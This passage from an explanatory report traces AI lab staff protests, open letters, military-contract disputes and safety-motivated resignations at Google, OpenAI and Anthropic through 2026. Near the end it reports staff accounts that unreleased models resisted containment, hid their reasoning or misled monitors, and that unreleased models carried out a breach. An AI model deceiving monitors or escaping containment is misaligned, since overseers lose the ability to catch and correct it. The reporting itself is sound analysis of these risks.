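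Critics also suspect large labs of using safety rules to keep smaller competitors out, though The Next Web points out that this motive is unproven. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Amodei defended Anthropic against a similar charge in August, saying the company tried hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies.

### The two letters of 2023

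Lab leaders had been more willing to sign some earlier warnings than others. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter calling on labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Prominent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, but Musk was the only leader of an AI company who did, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed it.

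Lab leaders accepted the extinction statement's more frightening claim but declined the pause letter's more demanding request, as the low-cost hypothesis would predict. They may also have had honest objections to the pause, such as doubt that six months would help or that other countries would comply. The 2026 letter falls between the two. Its signers make a definite request, unlike those of the extinction statement, but they address it to the government and ask only for preparation.

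### What happened afterwards

The day after the letter was published, Altman told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI development. On 6 August the Institute for Progress, a think tank, responded to the letter with 23 policy recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). These include using existing talks on AI between the United States and China to draw up joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying compliance. Fist, Khan and colleagues also write that the signers claimed frontier companies are close to fully automating AI research, but the signers wrote only that the companies believe they could be close.

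The US government did not take up the request. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September, Amodei said that Anthropic and its rivals must slow down. He promised to give outside evaluators access inside the company and asked for a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that labs could coordinate on safety. Altman said that OpenAI would match him, and Musk also agreed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Within days President Trump dismissed the idea, blaming "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. His view that "whoever wins with AI wins" follows the logic of the prisoner's dilemma but leaves out the possibility that winning could itself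 be dangerous.

Soon after the request for a waiver, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down, in a complaint based on the companies' own public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The suit supports the signers' claim that labs cannot easily coordinate without the government, though it does not prove that the companies agreed to slow down. Stephanie Chan of Google had mentioned antitrust rules as an obstacle in her July comment.

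The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some supporters of regulation were suspicious too. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed another way to organise safety talks between the labs. Gold (2026) judged in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that by late September the White House and its allies were almost alone in insisting that AI development accelerate without government ground rules.

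The September promises went further than the letter because they made commitments on behalf of two companies. But they came from chief executives, only one of whom had signed in July, and it is unclear whether the signers organised anything further as a group. Jacob Coxon signed the letter and resigned from Anthropic in September. Evan Hubinger, who also signed and agreed with Coxon's warning, stayed at the company. Jasmine Wang, who wrote in her comment that "we need to have a real slowdown option", lost her job at OpenAI in October.

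## Staff protest over military contracts, from Google in 2018 to the letters of 2026

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees asked the company to give up a contract with the US military, and Google let it lapse. Google signed a much broader military contract in 2026, although several hundred employees had asked it not to. Opposing a contract is closely related to signing a letter against it, so attitudes should predict action better here than they do for AI risk in general.

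### Project Maven

The US Department of Defense launched Project Maven in April 2017, according to The Washington Times (2018). The project used AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones, partly to help choose targets, and Google supplied some of the AI. In early 2018 Google staff wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company "should not be in the business of war". They wanted Google to cancel its part in Maven and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. Some defenders of the contract pointed out that Microsoft and Amazon were also involved, but the staff answered that this did not make the work "any less risky for Google" (Common Dreams, 2018).

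Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the contract at a companywide meeting, according to a New York Times report summarised in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. By 4 April more than 3,100 employees had signed the letter. Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter* puts the later total at nearly 4,000, and the resource centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) puts it slightly higher. Even 4,000 was a small minority of Google's tens of thousands of employees.

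In May the news site Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees had resigned in protest. Peter Asaro, who wrote in support of them, puts the number at "more than a dozen". A dozen resignations is roughly one for every 330 signatures.

Google then decided not to renew the contract. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. The protest therefore changed what Google did but did not stop the project.

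Google only partly met the staff's second demand. On 7 June 2018 it published AI principles that ruled out weapons designed mainly to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. But the company said it would still work with the military (Casilli, 2018, *Open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology*).

### How long the promises lasted

Google kept the ban on weapons work for less than seven years. On 4 February 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote a post announcing new principles without the bans on weapons and surveillance. He later said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Alex Turner, a former DeepMind research scientist who led much of the internal campaign in 2026, writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that this claim is impossible to reconcile with the post.

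Google had taken on other contentious government work before it changed the principles. In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud computing to the Israeli state. The contract barred both companies from denying service to particular government bodies, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Google has said the work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. TIME reported that in 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts.

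Other staff held sit-ins over Israeli military contracts that year, and Google fired more than two dozen people, according to TechRepublic's *Hundreds of Tech Workers to CEOs*. The firings gave anyone planning a protest a reason to be careful, but they do not show that Google would fire someone for signing a letter, which is less disruptive than a sit-in.

Google also made protests harder to organise. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company had afterwards closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network (Beatrice Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

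### The letters over Anthropic's dispute

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's existing contract ruled out using its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon gave the company until 27 February to drop those limits. Anthropic refused, and the government cancelled the company's contracts and labelled it a "supply-chain risk", a label previously given only to foreign companies.

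Staff at Google and OpenAI feared that their employers would accept the terms Anthropic had rejected.

| Date in 2026 | Addressed to | Request | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist | Adopt similar limits for Google's Gemini models | About 250 |
| Late February | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | Keep refusing the uses Anthropic had ruled out | 666 by 28 February, later nearly 1,000 |
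| 9 March | A federal court | Support Anthropic's case | 37 |
| 27 April | Sundar Pichai | Refuse classified military work | Over 600, later about 1,000 |

The Decoder reported more than 100 signatures on the first letter. The letter's organiser, Turner (2026), gives the figure of 250 in *Why I left Google DeepMind*.

The second letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, came from organisers outside the labs. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that about half of the signers had withheld their names when the letter had just over 450 signatures. By 28 February it had 573 signers from Google and 93 from OpenAI, whom the organisers had confirmed as current employees, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*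 gives a later total of nearly 1,000.

Only 24% of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day did so anonymously. It opposed no employer, and staff seem to have been more nervous about criticising a deal their own company might want.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Earlier that week Sam Altman had said OpenAI would also refuse to let its models run autonomous weapons, although he was already negotiating, according to a report in The Atlantic retold by Hvylya. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

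Anthropic sued the government on 9 March. Thirty-seven employees of Google and OpenAI, including Dean, backed it in an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders give a court their views on a case. Another signer, Irpan (2026), wrote in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* that he had considered the risk to his career but expected little damage. He generally favoured building career capital, he wrote, "but if you never spend it on things you believe in, what's the point?" Microsoft also filed a brief. Turner urged Google's lawyers to do the same, but the company did not.

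The brief may have influenced the Pentagon more than it did Google's management. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after protests. The signatures on the brief added to their worry that the company might back out again. If that report is right, the 2018 protest still affected how officials saw Google eight years later, even though the company had abandoned its ban on weapons work.

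### Google's deal and the people who left

On 27 April more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to reject classified military work, as AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports. They wrote that their closeness to the technology "creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). At almost the same time, news broke that Google had signed the deal.

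The contract states that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI added that Google must remove technical safeguards if they block a lawful use. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

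OpenAI apologized and promised to renegotiate after 93 signatures, a resignation and a customer boycott. Google did not agree to binding limits, although a protest letter there eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures. The size of a protest evidently did not determine the outcome, and OpenAI may have been responding mainly to its customers.

On 5 May, UK employees of DeepMind asked the company to recognise two unions. AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) reports that they wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, says theirs would be the first union at a frontier lab.

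A few people left. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, resigned in June, saying Google's management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Turner left on 9 June without another job and turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. Two more DeepMind staff, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was inadequate both for military use and for developing superintelligence safely, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

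These four resignations amount to one for every 150 to 250 signatures on the April letter, depending on the signature total used. The BBC spoke to others who were leaving, so the true number of resignations is probably higher. The ratio is close to that of 2018, and in both years almost everyone who signed stayed. Nobody has published a check of whether everyone who resigned had signed.

Resignations can also come long after the decision that caused them. Liguori stopped working the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, but did not formally resign until 20 October (Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*), so a count of resignations in May would have missed her. She had spent months trying to change Google from inside. Breese says that a senior manager refused her request to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, and that Google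 deleted links she had posted to articles containing the word "genocide".

### Asking people directly

Turner's account lets readers compare several acts within one company. His message in DeepMind's discussion channel, urging Google to stand with Anthropic, received more than 125 heart reactions. His petition to Dean got about 250 signatures in a day or two. The public court brief had 18 signers from DeepMind.

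More people signed the petition than clicked a heart, though signing was a bigger step. This was partly because Turner noted who had reacted and then approached them privately, while friends helped him find others. The petition also went to staff in another part of Google. He says the brief had few signatures partly because it was prepared in a hurry, and that he was responsible for eight of the 18. How many people act therefore depends on who asks them and how much time they have, as well as on how strongly they feel.

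Turner had less success with senior staff who had pledged in 2018 to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. They included Dean and Hassabis. Turner hoped that Dean would threaten to leave if Google signed a contract without limits. He drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules for Dean to propose, and met Dean for lunch in March. Hassabis later told Turner to send the draft to two senior policy staff, who never gave him a verdict.

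Turner infers from the lack of binding limits in the final contract that Dean did not threaten to leave. This is a guess, since Dean could have made the threat and still failed to get the limits. He left in August but did not publicly link his departure to the deal.

The pledge was also open to interpretation. Google had given up the power to prevent its AI from becoming part of an autonomous weapon, though it had not agreed to build one. Turner considers giving up that power a form of support. A signer could reasonably disagree, but it seems fair for Turner to ask those who stayed to explain their position.

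### Why 2026 went differently

Ordinary engineers had less bargaining power in 2026. Laura Nolan blamed layoffs and companies' belief that AI might replace engineers. A DeepMind employee told the BBC that a "pipeline" of people early in their careers could fill any vacancies. The most sought-after researchers had much more bargaining power. In 2024, Google agreed to a reported $2.7 billion licensing deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, who left again in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

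Turner therefore thought that losing 100 engineers would matter less to Google than losing ten stars, or Dean alone. He also thought Google could weaken a joint threat by several stars by offering some of them large bonuses to stay. The rest would then no longer know whether anyone else was still prepared to leave.

Fear of punishment had probably grown too. Google had fired protesters in 2024, and Liguori's contract forbade her from ever criticising the company. She told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation. Google replied that it had safe channels for raising concerns and policies against retaliation. Breese reports that in November 2026 an executive told UK staff the company would not enforce the ban on criticism against former staff.

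Google's management defended a military contract in both 2018 and 2026, but refusing such work had become riskier by 2026. Refusing in 2018 would mainly have lost Google a contract and some goodwill at the Pentagon, whereas by 2026 the company had just seen the government try to cut Anthropic off from military suppliers.

Both protests targeted a single decision, but staff in 2018 knew about Maven while Google could still decline to renew it. In 2026 Google negotiated in secret and never announced the deal internally. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 pm, and a week later a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues still had not heard. Staff cannot see how the military uses Gemini on classified networks, so they may never learn of a specific use they could ask Google to stop.

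The comparison suggests that staff turn concern into collective action more easily when they learn of a decision in time, have somewhere to organise, and believe the company could reverse it without too much harm. The lack of notice and the threat from the government are better documented than the effect of layoffs, for which the evidence is largely the impressions of a few current and former employees. There are only two main cases, and they differ in so many ways that nobody can tell how much each difference mattered.

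### Whether only the politics changed

A simpler explanation is that fewer people objected in 2026. The 2018 letter was pacifist, while the February letters accepted most military work and opposed two uses of AI. Irpan thought the government was entitled to end its contract with Anthropic but objected to the punishment. Turner signed the April letter though he did not think refusing all classified work was the right limit. On this view, staff protest when a contract conflicts with their politics, and the job market and the risk of dismissal make little difference.

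Politics clearly mattered to some individuals. Turner began his campaign after federal immigration officers killed two people in January, and Liguori began hers because of the war in Gaza. But politics alone does not explain why half of the early signers of *We Will Not Be Divided* hid their names, or why some staff had never heard of the deal. A survey of Google employees in both years could have shown whether fewer people objected or objectors had become less willing to sign, but none is known.

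If politics was the main cause, these protests are weaker evidence about people who fear that AI will escape human control. Biddle contrasts Liguori with researchers who resigned over that fear. But objections to military work can overlap with fear of losing control of AI. Turner argues that military staff running Gemini on isolated servers may not be trained to check its written reasoning for signs of deception, which would make a dangerous system harder to catch. Besides objecting to the military contracts, Liguori wrote in her resignation letter that racing to deploy AI agents in present-day society was "a terrible idea".

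## Resigning or staying: OpenAI in 2024 and the frontier labs in 2026

The Google employees who resigned over military contracts objected to one use of AI, but other lab staff have resigned because they think their employers are building dangerous AI too carelessly or too fast. Most of the known cases fall in two periods. In 2024 OpenAI lost nearly half of its staff working on long-term AI safety, and over about six weeks in 2026 researchers left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

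### Who left OpenAI in 2024

When Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever launched OpenAI's Superalignment team in July 2023, they warned publicly that AI far more capable than people could lead to human extinction. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike resigned in May 2024, complaining that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling to get computing power, according to the legal site Lawfare. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, report that he also accused OpenAI of putting new products ahead of safety. The company dissolved the team almost immediately after he resigned.

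Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, quit in April 2024. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work. He told Goldman (2024), for *Exodus at OpenAI*, that he had considered leaving before the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. The removal of three safety-minded directors afterwards "sealed the deal", and he later wished he had left sooner.

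William Saunders spent three years on the Alignment and Superalignment teams. Futurism's *Safety Theater* reports that he wanted OpenAI to work more like NASA's Apollo programme, which had enough backup systems to bring the Apollo 13 crew home. In his own essay, Saunders recalls that while he worked at OpenAI, he sometimes imagined he had been a nuclear physicist. After leaving, he and Kokotajlo wrote to the sponsor of a California AI safety bill, saying that OpenAI's complaints about the bill did not seem to be in good faith.

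| Person | Stated reason for leaving | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Leike | Safety came second to products | Safety research at Anthropic |
| Kokotajlo | No longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly | Founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Saunders | Safety came second to products | Public campaigning |
| Sutskever | A project that mattered to him personally | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
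| John Schulman, co-founder | Wanted to concentrate on alignment | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines |
| Miles Brundage, policy researcher | Wanted more independence | Policy research outside the labs |

The financial cost of leaving varied a great deal. Kokotajlo refused to sign an exit contract that would have barred him from criticising OpenAI, and expected to lose stock that made up most of his family's wealth. Leike and Schulman went to a company that competes with OpenAI for researchers, so they may have given up little or nothing.

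Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI and that only about 16 were left by August 2024. The departures can't all count as protests. Kokotajlo described them as "people sort of individually giving up", but also said he could not speak for everyone's reasons. Schulman, who is on the list of departures, wrote at the time that he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research, and Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely.

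More people left later in the year. Brundage's exit in October, covered in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024), is hard to classify because wanting independence from a company can reflect distrust of it. Steven Adler's is easier to classify because he reportedly called the labs' pursuit of AGI a risky gamble (Fortune, 2025). PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*, which covers Rosie Campbell's exit, reports that people who left around this time often cited changes in the company's culture and too little investment in safety.

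Most of their colleagues stayed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed in mid-2024 that most employees seemed content and that jobs at OpenAI were still highly sought after.

Leike's move to Anthropic makes sense for someone who thinks OpenAI is careless and Anthropic is careful, but less so for someone who mainly fears the race between labs, because Anthropic is in the race too. Counting resignations doesn't separate these two worries, although only the first is a reason to change employers and stay in the industry.

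### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because he considered it more cautious, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). He signed the July letter on pacing AI development, then left the industry in September 2026.

Coxon thought the two companies were failing in different ways. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to win the race because no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected the pressure to race would eventually make it cut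 corners.

His resignation was unusually costly. Anthropic's staff keep none of their stock if they leave within six months, and Coxon left after four. The company was preparing to go public at a valuation that Nolan says could approach $2 trillion. Coxon still owned stock in OpenAI, so he probably did not risk hardship. But someone who only wanted to change jobs would have had an excellent reason to wait two more months, so his choice is good evidence that his concern was strong.

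Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier lab to invest too little in safety. He thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach partly by luck. He worried most that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out, and he expected to do more about that from outside.

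Two AGI safety researchers at Google DeepMind, Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai, also left. Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, reports that Engels had enjoyed his job and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI before joining METR. Chughtai wanted to help more people work on reducing catastrophic risk. Both thought labs were improving AI's abilities faster than anyone was learning to make it safe.

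David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in early October, after three and a half years. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches. He criticized OpenAI's habits more than its rules. OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and then fixes them, and Robinson argued in an Atlantic essay that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted the kind of care that nuclear plants require, and repeated his criticism of the culture in an NPR interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. OpenAI responded that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

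Some earlier exits that year are harder to classify. In February, Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent people "loud quitting" from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week. One was Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic. He warned that "the world is in peril" and planned to study poetry, but CNN (2026) noted that he did not say exactly why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, an objection to the company's conduct that has little to do with losing control of AI.

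Working in a safety job also doesn't prove that someone is motivated by safety. WIRED reports that Lilian Weng, a former head of safety systems at OpenAI, left to help found Thinking Machines. Prominent researchers change employers for many reasons. Google DeepMind lost several in 2026, and *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) treats their departures mainly as a question of whether the lab can keep up with its rivals.

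### How rare such resignations are

The base rate depends on which resignations count. A narrow count for 2026 includes only people who publicly gave the risks of advanced AI as their main reason for leaving: Benton, Coxon, Robinson, Chughtai and Engels. A broad count adds Sharma, Hitzig and four people who left over military work (Caitlin Kalinowski of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori of Google DeepMind). The headcounts below are the LinkedIn figures from July 2026.

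| Lab | Narrow count | Broad count | Staff | Share who resigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 3 | 5,567 | 0.04–0.05% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 3 | 10,473 | 0.01–0.03% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 5 | 10,219 | 0.02–0.05% |
| Total | 5 | 11 | 26,259 | 0.02–0.04% |

That is two to four known resignations per 10,000 employees over about eleven months. The counts are too small to rank the labs. In the broad count, for example, one more resignation at Google DeepMind would raise its rate above Anthropic's.

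The true rate is certainly higher, because many people leave without giving a public reason, and some sign contracts that discourage them from giving one. But for the rate to reach 1%, about 263 people would have had to leave over safety, and the 11 known cases would be about one in 24 of them. That is possible but seems unlikely, given how eagerly journalists have looked for such people.

Far more people leave through ordinary turnover. If 10% of staff leave in a year, which would be low for technology companies, the three labs lose about 2,600 people, and the broad count is about one in 240 of those departures. If 20% leave, it is one in 480. So when someone quits, the reason is probably something other than concern about AI risk, unless they say otherwise.

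The resignation rate among concerned staff depends on how many staff are concerned, which no survey has measured. In Bao's survey, 62% of respondents saw high social risks. If the same share of the three workforces were concerned, the 11 resignations would be 0.07% of concerned staff. In the UCL survey, 3.4% named existential risk as their greatest worry, and at that share the resignations would be 1.2% of concerned staff. On either assumption, almost none of the concerned staff publicly resigned over safety.

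Concern could still make staff many times more likely to resign. Four of the five people in the narrow count worked on safety, and safety staff are a small part of each lab. If they make up 5% of staff, they resigned over AI risk at about 76 times the rate of everyone else. If they make up 20%, they resigned at 16 times the rate. Safety staff are presumably more worried than most of their colleagues, so this is the best available hint that worried staff are more likely to resign.

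It is only a hint, partly because safety researchers have other places to work. METR hired two of the four, and it has less need for salespeople. Safety researchers may also be more likely to explain publicly why they left, and reporters are more likely to notice when they do.

The choice of group matters just as much for 2024, when it could be accurate to say either that there was an exodus or that hardly anyone had left. The 14 people who had left by August were 47% of OpenAI's AGI safety staff but under 2% of the whole company, even using the previous November's headcount of 770.

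### People who share the worry and stay

Evan Hubinger, who managed Benton at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon but did not resign. He estimates a greater than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, but this estimate concerns future systems, and he rates the danger from current models as low. He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

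Hubinger seems to believe his own estimate of the danger. Benton writes that Hubinger means it and worked on the problem for years before there was money in it. A large risk can make a small contribution look valuable. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 lives on average. Hubinger has a strong reason to stay if he thinks his research does that much good, but an equally strong reason to leave if his presence helps Anthropic race and raises the chance by the same amount. We can't tell from his estimate of the danger whether his staying raises or lowers the risk.

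Hubinger stayed at Anthropic but criticized it publicly, saying under his own name that it had no plan for a lethal problem. Such criticism would be dangerous at many companies, but at Anthropic it seems to have been fairly safe. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also backed Coxon and stayed. He wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If he is right about seniority, people who work at a lab for years do not usually become less worried, although research on cognitive dissonance might suggest that they would. But this is one insider's impression, and employees who were worried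 enough to leave never became senior.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has far more power over the pace of development than either of them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes his view that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Nolan reports that OpenAI had started training a much more powerful model on 28 August, about a week before Pachocki published that view. He favoured voluntary slowdowns and binding rules for all companies, so continuing was consistent with his stated position. But the training run shows that a warning from even a very senior employee is little help in predicting what the company will do next.

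Coxon thought many of his colleagues stayed because they were fatalistic, assuming the race would happen anyway and trying to make their own part of it as safe as possible. Benton is more sympathetic but describes the same dilemma, in which people fear that less conscientious researchers will replace them if they stop and that they will take part in enormous harm if they continue.

### What staff told Axios in November

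*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates said that both labs had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it.

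Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, which is hard to reconcile with Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority. Marks may have been thinking mainly of Anthropic, or the executives may be worried but unwilling to act as their staff would like.

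These people argued inside their companies and talked to a reporter anonymously. Talking to the press can get someone fired, so it is more serious than signing the July letter. But even if all two dozen sources had worked at the two labs, they would be about 0.15% of the labs' combined staff. The word "many" is based on the sources' impressions of their colleagues, and nobody has published a count.

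OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. The Hugging Face attack supports Anthropic's point about internal models, because unreleased models carried it out. This also makes it harder for worried staff to reduce the risk, because even if they persuaded a company not to release a model, it would still be running internally.

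The doubts that Mills reports bear more directly on a particular decision than a general fear of extinction does. Someone who thinks a model is unsafe to release should oppose its release, but need not resign if the company holds it back. People who want all training to stop have more reason to resign, because their employer is training models every day. If the labs released these models anyway, it would be a good test of whether staff who doubt the models are safe to release act on those doubts.

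### Bengio's case for leaving

Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who developed modern AI, put the argument for resigning in an open letter to lab staff in October 2026. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, makes four main claims:

- Safety work inside the labs is not slowing the race enough, and can conflict with the companies' main aim of shipping the next model.
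- No company and no country is ready to build superintelligence safely, so it does not help for the most careful one to get there first.
- Governments are unlikely to regulate in time.
- People who leave have somewhere useful to go, such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

Bengio also writes that for years he told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution, because he wanted to continue the work he loved. Buttlar and his co-authors describe this kind of belief change. Kokotajlo likewise warned that pay and majority opinion shape what lab staff consider reasonable. These accounts give employees good reason to distrust convenient arguments for staying, though such arguments may still be correct.

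Bengio has an interest too, since he is recruiting. He admits that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders, which is the main weakness in his case.

The first reply to Bengio is that staff who stay can shape decisions, because someone inside the lab has to argue for a delay. Labs do sometimes hold back: Anthropic postponed a training run, and OpenAI paused after the Hugging Face breach. But neither company has shown that pressure from staff was the cause, and a serious security incident might have been enough on its own.

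Some of the people who tried hardest to influence their employers from inside gave up. Leike led a team that OpenAI had publicly promised computing power, but he struggled to get it. Robinson took part in 12 launches and concluded that the culture was broken. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* that Turner's campaign at Google also ended in his resignation. But people who won their arguments had less reason to leave and talk to journalists, so these stories overstate how often insiders fail.

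A fair test would need each lab's record of internal objections. Researchers could take every launch that safety staff wanted to delay, count how many the lab delayed or changed, and compare that rate with the rate for similar launches that nobody objected to. An outside evaluator with access to internal documents might be able to do this.

Leaving can also have influence. paddo counted 169 million views of Coxon's posts within a week, 28 times as many as for Leike's resignation. Axios lists members of Congress from both parties who called for action within about a day, including Ted Cruz, usually a strong advocate of racing China. However, policymakers in Washington were already alarmed by the Hugging Face breach, and the attention may not lead to legislation. The 2024 resignations drew much less notice, so the next person to quit cannot count on as much attention as Coxon received.

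The most common defence of staying is that a replacement might care less about risk. This is plausible for an ordinary engineer at a company with many applicants. It works less well for safety staff, because a lab may not replace them at all, but an empty post may be worse for safety than a less committed successor. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after its leaders left, although Kokotajlo said that some members moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

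The argument also weakens as more people leave together. A lab can easily replace one experienced researcher, but would struggle to replace a hundred at once. Bengio was addressing all safety-minded staff, but each of them has to decide without knowing how many others will leave. Researchers could test the argument by comparing the people who left with their replacements on what they thought about AI risk when they were hired and how often they objected to decisions, and by checking how long each post stayed empty.

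**Safety research needs access to the models.** The Axios report strengthens this reply. If the strongest models are far ahead of the public ones, outside researchers may be studying systems that lack the most dangerous behaviour. This would get worse if labs stopped releasing their best models.

Benton and Engels evidently believed that they could still do useful work at METR, which investigated the Hugging Face breach. Researchers could test this belief by giving inside and outside teams the same safety question and comparing what they find, first with the outsiders limited to public models and then with full access. If outsiders with full access found as much as the insiders, the case for staying would be weaker at labs that grant such access. Even then, a discovery improves safety only if the company acts on it, and Bengio warns that safety work sometimes conflicts with the aim of shipping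 the next model.

### How one worry leads to opposite choices

These disagreements are about what would happen if a particular person left. A simple model makes this clearer. Let D be the amount by which leaving would reduce the risk:

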